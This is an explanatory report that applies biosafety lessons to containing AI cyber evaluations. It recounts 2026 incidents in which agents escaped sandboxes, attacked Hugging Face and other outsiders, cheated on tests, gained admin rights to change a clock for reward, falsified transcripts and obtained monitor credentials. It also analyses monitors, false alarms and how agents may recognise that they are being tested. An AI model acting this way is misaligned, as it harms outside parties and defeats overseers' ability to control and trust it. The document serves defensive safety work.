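| Laboratory test | What it establishes | Equivalent check on an evaluation |
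|---|---|---|
| Release smoke at a doorway and watch where it drifts | Air flows into the laboratory | Try every outbound path from inside the sandbox, including paths through other services |
| Stop an exhaust fan or cut the power | Air does not flow back out when equipment fails | Stop the network filter and confirm that traffic stops with it |
| Send a harmless aerosol at the exhaust filter and measure the air behind it | The filter does not leak | Send a harmless marked message and look for it on a machine outside |
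| Set off the alarms | Staff will learn about a failure | Attempt a forbidden connection and confirm that a person receives the alert |

For the first check, testers need a list of every service the sandbox can reach and everything those services can reach in turn. Just trying to open a website directly would have missed the package service through which OpenAI's agents got out.

The check can also fail. The CDC's plates may have carried over enough of the chemicals to suppress growth, so an empty plate was weaker evidence of sterility than it seemed. Microbiologists can guard against this by adding a few live organisms to a treated sample and confirming that they grow. Testers can likewise open one path on purpose before the agent starts, see whether the check detects it, then close it and check again.

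A test environment needs checking more than once a year because it can change much faster than a building's ventilation. An engineer can change a firewall rule in a minute. Testers should run the full set of checks before each evaluation and after any change to the network or its services. They should also repeat the connection checks during long runs, since somebody could change a setting partway through. Anthropic's incident runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

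A new type of task should also count as a change, even if it runs on the same machines. The CDC laboratory had a procedure for DNA and made its error when it started preparing proteins. US select agent rules now require laboratories to review each inactivation procedure every year and after any change or failure.

A written contract should assign responsibility for these checks. After the 2014 exposure, the CDC decided that a laboratory sending out inactivated material must confirm and document that the material is dead, and that the receiving laboratory must confirm it again. For an AI evaluation, the contractor could check the environment and hand over the results, and the developer could repeat the check from inside the sandbox. The developer should use its own tools, because a faulty script shared by both companies would give them the same wrong answer.

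The contract should also list the permitted connections, specify who must be told about changes, and forbid any run until both companies have recorded a pass. Such a contract would have required someone to compare Anthropic's prompt with Irregular's network settings before the first run.

### Why clean runs are weak evidence

A tester with a long record of uneventful runs might think that these checks are unnecessary. As with laboratory escapes, the chance that *n* independent runs all pass without a breach is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance of a breach in one run. To find the highest *p* that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

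(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 50 clean runs, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 6%, and after 1,000, as high as 0.3%.

By the same rule, if each run has probability *p* of a breach, a tester needs about 3/*p* runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review led to a breach, a rate that would require about 70,000 runs. Counting three incidents instead of six runs, the tester would need about 141,000. At $85 a run, the price of a full attempt at AISI's simulated company network, 70,000 runs would cost about $6 million. The tester also would not learn that the sandbox was open until a model broke into somebody's systems.

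The breaches were rare because the models usually kept to their simulated targets, even though the affected environments had an internet connection available. A sandbox that had never been sealed could therefore build up a long record of clean runs. A direct check for the connection would very likely have found it on the first attempt.

How often a model misbehaves also depends on the model and the task. In AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5.1 tried to attack outsiders in 0.3% of runs. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, it took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time. The two tests counted different things, but the hundredfold gap is a good reason not to assume that a low rate on one set of tasks will hold on another.

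Adversarial testing, in which people or models attack the sandbox, deals with this problem by looking for the worst case. An agent told to escape can devote its whole run to finding flaws that an agent with a solvable task might never encounter. Checking a list of known paths would not have revealed the flaws that OpenAI's agents found in the package service, because nobody had discovered them yet.

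A failed escape attempt is limited evidence that the isolation works. The model may have run out of budget or not tried its hardest, and a later model may succeed. Testers will learn more by also using other models and human specialists, and by allowing a larger budget than the evaluation will have. Repeating the attempt 1,000 times with the same model and applying the rule of three does not fix the problem, because the model is likely to overlook the same flaw each time. If any attempt succeeds, the repair counts as a change to the environment, and the checks start again from the beginning.

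## Making the test itself less hazardous

According to the agency's own review, the CDC laboratory that sent out undertreated anthrax in 2014 could have run its experiment with a strain that does not cause disease. With that strain, the same mistakes would have endangered nobody.

Using a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one is an example of what safety engineers call substitution. In the hierarchy of controls, their usual ranking of protective measures, only removing the hazard altogether ranks higher. Physical barriers come third, ahead of rules for staff and protective clothing. A harmless organism stays harmless even if every barrier fails, so safety doesn't depend on the barriers working every time.

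### What a harmless virus can show

Biologists can often work with a weakened strain or a harmless relative. Tuberculosis researchers often start with *Mycobacterium smegmatis*, which grows quickly and rarely makes people ill. For some viruses, researchers can build a pseudovirus. To make one for COVID-19, they take a different virus, remove genes it needs to multiply, and coat it with the spike protein that the COVID-19 virus uses to enter cells. They also add a gene that makes infected cells glow. The resulting particle can enter a cell once but can't multiply and spread to other cells.

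A researcher can mix these particles with a patient's antibodies at BSL-2 and count how many cells light up. The result shows whether the antibodies stop the spike from getting the virus into cells. It cannot show how fast the real virus multiplies, how ill it makes an animal, or what a mutation outside the spike does. Researchers still have to grow the real virus at BSL-3 to answer those questions.

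AI testers cannot copy this method directly, because the dangerous thing in their laboratory is also the thing they want to measure. A weaker model would be safer but would reveal little about the stronger one. They can mostly substitute only the agent's surroundings and its task. A rough formula shows why that helps:

P(harm) = P(agent looks outside) × P(it gets out, if it looks) × P(someone is harmed, if it gets out)

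Barriers reduce only the middle factor. If testers cut the first from 20% to 2%, the risk falls tenfold with the same barriers.

### Replacing the agent's surroundings

| Realistic feature | Safer substitute | What the substitute cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Company network connected to the internet | Offline cyber range | Attacks through outside suppliers and cloud services |
| Live package service | Library of packages copied in before the run | Whether the agent would find a useful tool outside the library |
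| The web | Saved pages with their own search index | Use of pages that nobody saved |
| Email and code-hosting sites | Simulated services with scripted or AI-written replies | How real people would respond |
| Plausible company name | A name that no outsider can own | Very little, unless the name gives the test away |

OpenAI now also uses saved web pages in place of the live internet during training. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a misconfigured DNS server let a model get online during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI paused its top training work for 11 days. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a Chinese account of the new system, OpenAI saves and indexes real web pages, and its models practise searching and browsing on the copies. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*,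 published on 23 October, calls this an "offline world". Anthropic had cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations two weeks earlier.

A saved copy of the web still needs barriers around it. OpenAI's machines need some outside connections for logs, performance data and authentication. When the company told its strongest models to attack the new environment, they found flaws. Constantin reports that none offered an easy escape that OpenAI's monitors would have missed, but the company expects future models to find more flaws.

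Invented names also need care, since OpenAI confirmed that the one in Irregular's test matched a real domain. Testers could register the name themselves or use an ending such as ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can own an address under it. The reserved endings are safer, but seeing ".test" gives an agent a strong hint that it is in a test.

The easiest measure is to tell the agent what is in scope. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tried this with ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks its agents had been working on. It replaced the plain research prompt with the prompt and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, this change could reduce the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its previous level.

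This is the closest AI testers have come to a weakened strain, since the model is the same but much less likely to attack bystanders. Testers should check that the new prompt does not also lower the model's score on legitimate targets. A prompt can still fail, and *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance the Australian government issued in November, warns testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

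### Tasks with no solution

An unsolvable task used to be mainly a waste of computing time. In July, OpenAI wrote that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox. A newer model, which can work towards a goal for long periods, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

ExploitGym warned that some of its 898 tasks might be impossible. OpenAI checked its internal results and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unsanctioned message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one (0.93/198 compared with 0.07/700).

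The figure does not prove that impossible tasks caused the break-in. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, and agents discuss the tasks they are stuck on. If OpenAI had removed the 198, agents might have looked for help with the hardest of the remaining 700.

OpenAI's training records are better evidence of cause, because they show what agents did after they got stuck. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive without internet access. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to get online through the package service and failed. Another agent had to publish a post with a specified time on a mock social media site that offered no way to set the time. It gained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

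Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the message board. OpenAI had given some agents far larger budgets than its products allow, to measure the most its models could do. This pattern would be expected if agents try legitimate approaches first and then run out of them. Testers could raise the budget in stages and check what the agents are doing before each increase.

A test needs some tasks that current models cannot solve, or it cannot measure how much better the next model is. A better rule than removing every unsolved task is to require a worked solution from the task's author and run it in the finished environment, where a missing file or blocked connection may have broken a sound task. Testers could also let agents report that a task is impossible and give them credit when they are right.

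### Cheating in AISI's evaluations

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, examined how often models break the rules of a cyber test. It counted an action as cheating if the action was out of scope or expressly forbidden and the model used it as a shortcut to the goal. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), AISI studied five models with 475 runs each. All five tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which would be about 67 runs.

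AISI counted the attempts with an automated monitor and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor probably missed some. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. AISI thinks how developers train a model matters a great deal, so testers cannot predict cheating from capability scores alone.

Common methods included searching the internet for the solution, attacking systems that were not targets and probing the evaluation software for answers. The most serious case again involved an impossible task, which AISI had accidentally misconfigured. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. Four days after the study came out, agents in another AISI evaluation, which still had open internet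 access, began acting against real people.

Cheating also makes results less accurate, because a model that finds the answer online appears to have a skill it may lack. AISI reads transcripts by hand to keep such successes out of its published results. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because they were looking for solutions to ExploitGym tasks. For tests like these, removing internet access makes the test safer and its results more accurate.

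### What AISI changed

UK AISI tightened controls on internet access and, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. These changes let it resume most of its evaluations in October. It describes them as the first phase of the work.

Reassessing test design is the change closest to substitution, because it covers what goes into a test as well as what surrounds it. It is also the hardest change for an outsider to verify. An inspector can check in a minute whether a connection is blocked, but would need to understand the task to judge whether the agent should have had a connection at all.

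### Errors in both directions

An offline test can understate what an attacker could do, because the agent cannot download new tools, look up recently published flaws or deceive employees as real attackers do. OpenAI's agents made progress partly by finding credentials that strangers had left exposed online. Testers can plant fake credentials in a saved copy of the web and see whether an agent finds and uses them, but that does not show how many real ones it would find.

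Artificial tests can also overstate an attacker's chances. In the 2025 talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Mahmoud Ghanem criticised capture-the-flag tasks for their lack of realism and for representing defensive monitoring poorly. AISI built its own ranges partly to correct this, yet Zero Energy, its hardest, still has some of the same problems. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's caveats:

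- Nobody was defending the network, although automated protection was running on its machines.
- AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it worked poorly in the simulation.
- A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old systems that most companies accumulate.

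The first three made the attack easier. The last could have made it harder or easier, since real users can report an attack or fall for one. AISI also thinks a larger budget or a human helper could have improved the models' results. Adding internet access to Zero Energy would have corrected only a few of these errors, and most of the others can be fixed offline.

The other drawback is that agents may recognise an artificial setting. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, a sandboxed agent worked out from the nature of its deployment and its knowledge of AISI's work that it was in an evaluation. GPT-6 Astra also usually recognised that AISI's October simulations were not real.

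Whether an agent knows its target is fake matters less in a test of skill than in a test of behaviour. The agent still has to break in, so the score remains useful unless the agent holds back on purpose. In an alignment test, an agent that spots the simulation may behave better than usual. Testers who study behaviour therefore have a stronger reason to want a realistic setting, and they need containment too. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents in an outside company's alignment evaluation probed the research group's site and impersonated staff. The agents did not reach any private data.

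One of Anthropic's models attacked a real company after deciding that it was on a copy of the internet. Better simulations may make this mistake more likely, because a model that spends its whole training on saved web pages will usually have been right to assume it is on a copy. This is speculation, but it is a reason to give agents limits that apply whether or not they think a system is real.

### Which tests still need a live connection

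Some realistic tests are worth their risk. Biologists trust pseudovirus results partly because they have checked them against results from the live virus. AI testers could make a similar comparison by running a small set of tasks on both a saved copy of the web and the live web. If the scores are close, testers can rely on offline results for most other work. If the live scores are much higher, they know roughly how far the offline tests understate the danger. Without that comparison, a developer might release a model whose abilities it had underestimated.

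Zero Energy was a valuable test even though it broke a sensible safety rule. AISI planted no route through the network, so it had no worked solution to prove that the range could be solved. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and a cautious tester might have dropped the range as impossible. OpenAI's two newer models then solved it, and the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. But GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours, and a long run on a task with no known solution is the combination that led OpenAI's agents to probe their sandbox. A test like this belongs at the highest containment tier even if it is offline.

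Before a live test, the tester should state which question offline tests have left open. The agent should be able to reach only a short list of destinations, and any outsiders it may contact should have agreed to take part, as companies do when they hire people to attack their systems. The tester should do no more runs than the comparison needs, and someone who can stop the runs should watch them.

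## Noticing an escape and stopping the work

Someone monitoring a test can prevent harm only if they recognise an escape early and have the authority to stop the work. In biology, weeks or months can pass between a release and its discovery, because infected people may feel well at first and then seem to have an ordinary illness. AI agents leave written records of nearly everything they do, so testers should be able to notice an escape much sooner. OpenAI had those records and several alerts in summer 2026 but did not stop its tests in time.

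### SARS in Beijing and brucella in Lanzhou

The two Chinese researchers GAO describes, who were exposed to SARS virus that had not been properly inactivated, worked at the national virology institute in Beijing. According to WHO bulletins from the time, the first, a 26-year-old student, fell ill on 25 March 2004. A Beijing hospital treated her for pneumonia, and a nurse there fell ill on 5 April. Five of the nurse's contacts, including relatives, also caught SARS. The student also travelled by train to her home province of Anhui, where her mother, a doctor, looked after her. The mother fell ill on 8 April and died on 19 April.

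On 22 April, Chinese officials reported the nurse as a suspected case, and the infection was traced to the student and her institute. They closed the institute the next day. A second researcher had been ill since 17 April. The outbreak ended with nine cases and one death.

SARS usually takes two to ten days to cause symptoms, so the second researcher probably caught it between 7 and 15 April, at least about two weeks after the student fell ill. If the institute had recognised her illness and closed in March, he probably would not have caught it. Isolating her at once could also have protected her mother, the nurse and the nurse's contacts, so eight of the nine cases were potentially avoidable.

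The release in Lanzhou ended long before anyone knew about it. City health officials found that a factory making brucellosis vaccine for animals had used expired disinfectant between 24 July and 20 August 2019, which left live bacteria in the exhaust from its fermentation tanks. The wind carried them to a veterinary research institute nearby. The institute reported infections on 28 November, 100 days after the faulty disinfection ended, and the factory shut its vaccine workshop on 7 December.

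Brucellosis can cause fever and joint pain for months, though it rarely spreads between people and officials reported no deaths. Known cases rose from 181 at the institute in December 2019 to 3,245 across the city in September 2020, and eventually to 10,528, according to Blacksell and colleagues. Wider testing probably explains most of that growth. The workshop closed in December, too late to help any of these people, but a routine check of the disinfectant in July might have ended the release within days.

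### Health checks, alarms and the authority to stop

A laboratory can look for escapes by monitoring its staff. People who work with dangerous pathogens often give a blood sample before they start, which the laboratory stores to compare with a later one if they fall ill. They have to report fevers. After a known exposure, such as a needlestick, a doctor may ask them to take their temperature daily until the incubation period ends. Some carry a card listing the organisms they handle, which they can show to outside doctors. Such a card might have helped doctors in Beijing recognize SARS weeks sooner in March 2004, when the disease was not known to be circulating anywhere.

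Staff health checks would have done much less in Lanzhou, where most of the infected people did not work at the factory. Equipment alarms are more useful for that kind of release. At the door of a BSL-3 laboratory, a gauge shows whether air is flowing inward, and an alarm can sound if the flow fails. The laboratory should decide in advance that staff will close their containers, make the work safe and leave, and that nobody will go back until an engineer has found the fault. Staff then do not have to decide in the middle of an experiment whether it is important enough to continue.

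Someone also needs the power to overrule the people running the experiment. American select agent rules require each registered laboratory to name a responsible official with authority to act on its behalf. Many institutions allow their biosafety officer to close a laboratory and encourage any worker to stop a procedure that looks unsafe. These arrangements work best when the person who stops the work does not lose a publication or miss a deadline by doing so.

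### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report contains enough dates to compare what its staff knew with what they did.

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Did not stop the activity |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the research network | Investigated, but let the evaluation continue |
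| 4–5 July | The package service crashed, and responders found that someone had administrator rights | Took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new alert listed | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Began stopping the evaluation that day |
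| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Linked the two incidents and told Hugging Face |

The alert on 27 June was probably the best opportunity to stop the run. OpenAI's responders traced the alert to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way through the network. Two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, they had identified two of the things that made it possible, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

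Stopping that run would not have been enough by itself, because according to METR the break-in began with ExploitGym runs launched from 7 July. If OpenAI had stopped on 27 June, fixed only the flaws it knew about and restarted, the result might have been the same. But a longer stop would have given someone time to ask what else the agents were doing.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read OpenAI's stored secrets and took over one of its machines. One agent solved its task three minutes before the shutdown began.

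The shutdown then took much longer than a day. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym launches by 20 July. On 23 July, staff reported that all work using the research model and related models had ended, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the research model. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family. Stopping a model requires an up-to-date list of where its copies are running, which OpenAI apparently did not have.

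### Why the early warnings went no further

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The company accepts in its technical report that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

Part of the explanation is that information did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that an internal team saw the message board and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board or understand its importance. They treated the crash as a security problem with one service, and their rebuild wiped the message board only as a side effect.

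OpenAI also found that the agents' behaviour did not fit its usual categories. A security team might see a compromised server and an alignment team might see a model cheating on a task, but neither team was responsible for incidents that involved both. The company's automated monitoring of models' written reasoning had mostly covered internal coding work, so it offered little help with research evaluations.

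This explanation fits the late-May observation better than the alert on 27 June. By then, the responders themselves had found the message board and knew how agents were using the service. OpenAI does not say why they thought the run could continue, or whether they told anyone more senior. METR's outside investigators did not answer these questions either, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded OpenAI's investigation process, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the warnings.

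Something similar seems to have happened in Beijing. The hospital knew that a young woman had pneumonia, and the institute knew that it worked with SARS, but nobody acted on these two facts together until a nurse was seriously ill.

### Three days at AISI

AISI's agents began acting against real people on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found malicious code the agent had proposed to a public project. AISI stopped all related evaluations, isolated the machines and blocked internal access to its most capable models. All runs ended within an hour of the alert.

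AISI was partly lucky to get the alert. The agent's activity looked suspicious because it had used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. An agent that deceived people over an ordinary connection might not have set off an alert. AISI acknowledges that live monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

| Case | Start | Recognition | Delay | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
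| Beijing, 2004 | First researcher fell ill, 25 March | 22 April | 28 days | Health workers treating a nurse |
| Lanzhou, 2019 | Faulty disinfection began, 24 July | 28 November | 127 days | A neighbouring institute |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Hugging Face |
| AISI, 2026 | Actions against outsiders, 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | AISI's security team |

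The delays are much shorter in the AI cases, but agents work faster than infections spread. At Hugging Face, agents went from running commands on one server to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Nine days was far too long, and even three would have been too long. OpenAI's delay would be 55 days if counted from the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May.

AISI stopped its runs faster than OpenAI did on 19 July, but AISI's job was easier because it had 122 runs of one evaluation and the people who understood the test were available to look at the alert. METR reports that OpenAI's ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, but a tester that starts that many still needs a way to stop them all.

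### The new rules, tested against the old timeline

OpenAI has expanded its automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

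The pause rule would probably have made the biggest difference. On 27 June, responders confirmed the activity was real, so under the new rule they should have paused the run. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. Both examples assume OpenAI would have classed the alerts as serious enough to require a pause. In August it was still developing its severity levels and the tools to stop evaluations across the company.

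OpenAI also claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about cheating and going beyond their task. But the claim rests on OpenAI's own analysis, and METR did not check it. OpenAI has not published the monitor's false alarm rate or said which action would have triggered the alert.

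For its review of old runs, OpenAI also adjusted its monitoring to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the current monitor includes those adjustments, its success on the same incident is weak evidence that it would catch a different one. Paging staff earlier might not have changed the outcome, since they had received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue.

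The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes classifiers that check the model's internal activity at every token and need about 20% more computing power. OpenAI requires them for its most capable training runs. The article describes the 30-minute goal as starting with the concerning activity itself, but in the technical report it starts when a monitor surfaces that activity. Under the report's version, a response could still meet the goal even if no monitor noticed the escape for a week.

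UK AISI introduced live monitoring before its October restart, meant to flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. The evidence for it is a statement from the institute itself, which has not published how many actions the monitor catches or how quickly staff respond.

Unannounced drills would provide better evidence for both organisations. Someone could plant a harmless but forbidden action in a run and time how long it takes for a person to receive the alert and for every related run to end. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly test its controls, which could supply part of this evidence. Publishing the response times would let outsiders judge whether the 30-minute rule works.

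### How many alarms would be false

A rule that pauses work unless someone clears the alarm can become very costly if most alarms are false. Suppose that a monitor flags 95% of the runs in which an agent breaks into an outside system, and also flags 1% of harmless runs. Write *s* for the first figure, *f* for the second and *r* for the share of runs with a real break-in. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

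P(real, given an alarm) = s × r / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

The result depends heavily on how rare the real cases are. The table uses rates from Anthropic's July review and AISI's July evaluation, although the two organisations counted different kinds of behaviour.

| Share of runs with a real case | Harmless runs flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 23,500 (Anthropic) | 1% | 0.4% |
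| 1 in 23,500 (Anthropic) | 0.01% | 29% |
| 1 in 12 (AISI) | 1% | 89% |

Across the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, an alarm with a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 1,400 false alarms and catch five or six real cases. If staff needed 30 minutes to clear each alarm, they would spend about 700 hours on the false ones. After a few hundred false alarms, a tired responder might reasonably expect the next one to be false too.

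False alarms are more likely in longer runs. If a monitor checks each action separately and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless actions, a run of 1,000 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of raising at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9999^1000).

A second monitor that reviews every alarm can help. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms in the first example and kept 95% of the real ones, people would see about 14 false alarms instead of 1,400, and the two monitors together would still catch about 90% of real cases. This assumes that the monitors make independent mistakes, but two monitors built on the same model may well miss the same things.

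When testers are unsure whether an alarm is real, they can also pause only the run that set it off. If that run turns out to be harmless, they lose only some time and computing power, and they will probably be more willing to pause it if they know this. If they confirm a boundary violation, they should stop every run that shares a service with that run, since OpenAI's agents passed what they found to each other.

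### What monitors can miss

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that many monitoring methods are new and that their limits are poorly understood. The monitor is often a second AI model that reads the first model's actions and its written reasoning about what to do next.

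The method works only if the evidence remains informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the models AISI tests before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected. OpenAI's claim about its monitor therefore applies best to the models of July 2026, since a later model might give fewer signs of what it was planning.

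The records may also be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records, but METR did not check OpenAI's. Either way, testers should keep some records where an agent cannot alter them, such as network logs on a separate system.

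AISI caught its agent through network traffic, without first reading its reasoning. Network monitoring can detect an unexpected connection even if the agent's reasoning looks innocent, while monitoring the reasoning may reveal a plan before any traffic leaves. Using both is worthwhile if they do not share credentials or administrators, since an agent may obtain a monitor's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July.

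Even a good monitor may detect an escape only after it has affected someone outside. Testers can reduce this risk by having the monitor block dangerous actions until a person approves them. OpenAI's coding product already uses a version of this approach, with a second model reviewing actions that need extra permissions. In preliminary experiments on records from the Hugging Face incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested, but the ones it missed could still have been enough for a break-in.

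### When to start again

OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July with the known flaws blocked, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC. The company had repaired the service without understanding what the agents had been using it for.

After its anthrax incident in 2014, the CDC was slower to restart. It stopped its BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories from sending out biological material and reviewed them one at a time before letting each resume. Laboratories with sound procedures lost some working time, but the individual reviews kept the agency from treating a problem as solved everywhere when one laboratory still had it.

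OpenAI's restart rules after 20 July are closer to this. OpenAI considers each type of work separately and requires a restricted environment, network limits, suitable prompts, monitoring and review. It did not let even lower-risk cyber evaluations resume automatically. AISI likewise made its promised changes a condition for resuming its riskiest evaluations.

OpenAI was also concerned about its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early evidence that Astra might reach the critical level for cyber capability in the company's safety framework. Anyone deciding whether to restart should consider the next model as well as the one that escaped, because monitoring that is adequate for the old model may fail with the new one.

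Before restarting, the tester should write down what the agents did, how they did it and why nobody stopped them earlier. Someone outside the evaluation team should approve the explanation and the repairs, and the isolation checks should start again from the beginning. The first runs should be few, and people should watch them constantly, as a laboratory worker keeps taking their temperature after an exposure. On 7 July, one day of constant watching might have been enough to catch the agents going back online.

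## Reporting incidents and near misses

A tester that notices an escape can repair its own sandbox, but testers whose sandboxes have the same fault learn nothing from the escape unless someone tells them. Biological laboratories have had reporting rules for years. The worst known anthrax leak shows the danger of a government hiding an accident instead of reporting it.

### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

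In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began falling ill with anthrax. At least 66 of them died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took the hospital records. American officials suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city, but they could not check. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought the meat explanation plausible. Meselson later led the team that disproved it.

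President Boris Yeltsin said in 1992 that the military had been responsible. Meselson's team visited the city that year and again in 1993, then published *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* in the journal *Science* in 1994. It combined several kinds of evidence:

- **Autopsies.** Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from 42 victims. The damage was mainly in the chest, so the victims had breathed the spores in. Infected meat would mostly have damaged the gut.
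- **Locations.** The team asked survivors and relatives where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip between Compound 19 and the southern edge of the city.
- **Animals.** Livestock had died in villages farther along the same line, up to about 50 km away.
- **Weather.** Records showed that the wind had blown along that line on 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill.

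Contaminated meat could not explain why the victims' locations fell along a line that matched the wind direction on a single day. Some victims fell ill about six weeks after the release. Antibiotics can prevent illness from inhaled anthrax if people take them before symptoms start, so an honest warning in the first few days would probably have saved lives.

The leak may have begun with a missing report. According to a later, second-hand account by Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, a worker removed a clogged exhaust filter and left a note about it, but a supervisor did not copy the note into the logbook. The next shift then started the machines without a filter.

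Meselson's team could work from graves, weather records and samples that two doctors had kept. An outsider investigating an AI test has access to less evidence, because the tester holds the transcripts and most of the network logs.

### What laboratories must report

An American laboratory must tell the Federal Select Agent Program immediately when it discovers the theft, loss or release of a select agent, and send a written form within seven days. For a release, the form covers the agent and estimated quantity, the time and place, how many people may have been exposed, and how the laboratory responded. Federal law allows fines of up to $500,000, before adjustment for inflation, for an organisation that breaks the select agent rules. The Program publishes yearly totals of reported incidents but doesn't name the laboratories.

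In Canada, a licensed laboratory must inform the public health agency "without delay" if it has reason to believe that an incident has caused, or may have caused, disease. It must file a follow-up report within 30 days, or within 15 for the pathogens that pose the greatest security risk. The agency then publishes an analysis of causes and rates, which is more useful to other laboratories than a yearly total.

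Neither country requires laboratories to report every near miss. Under Canadian guidance, laboratories should record and investigate near misses themselves, generally without notifying the agency. But both countries receive many reports of incidents that turn out to be harmless, because laboratories have to report before anyone knows whether a person is infected.

### Why people do not report

A legal duty to report incidents doesn't guarantee that institutions will report them. When a researcher at Texas A&M caught brucellosis in 2006, the university was obliged to report the infection but did not do so until the following year, after the Sunshine Project had asked for its records. The CDC suspended the university's select agent work, and the university later paid a $1 million settlement.

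Some people don't report incidents because they fear penalties, but people also fail to report when reporting takes time and brings them no benefit. In 2007, Makary and colleagues published a survey of 699 trainee surgeons in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The trainees had not reported 51% of their most recent needlestick injuries, most often because they lacked time. When the patient was at high risk of carrying an infection such as HIV, only 16% went unreported. Reporting benefits a surgeon in that position, who needs testing and perhaps treatment.

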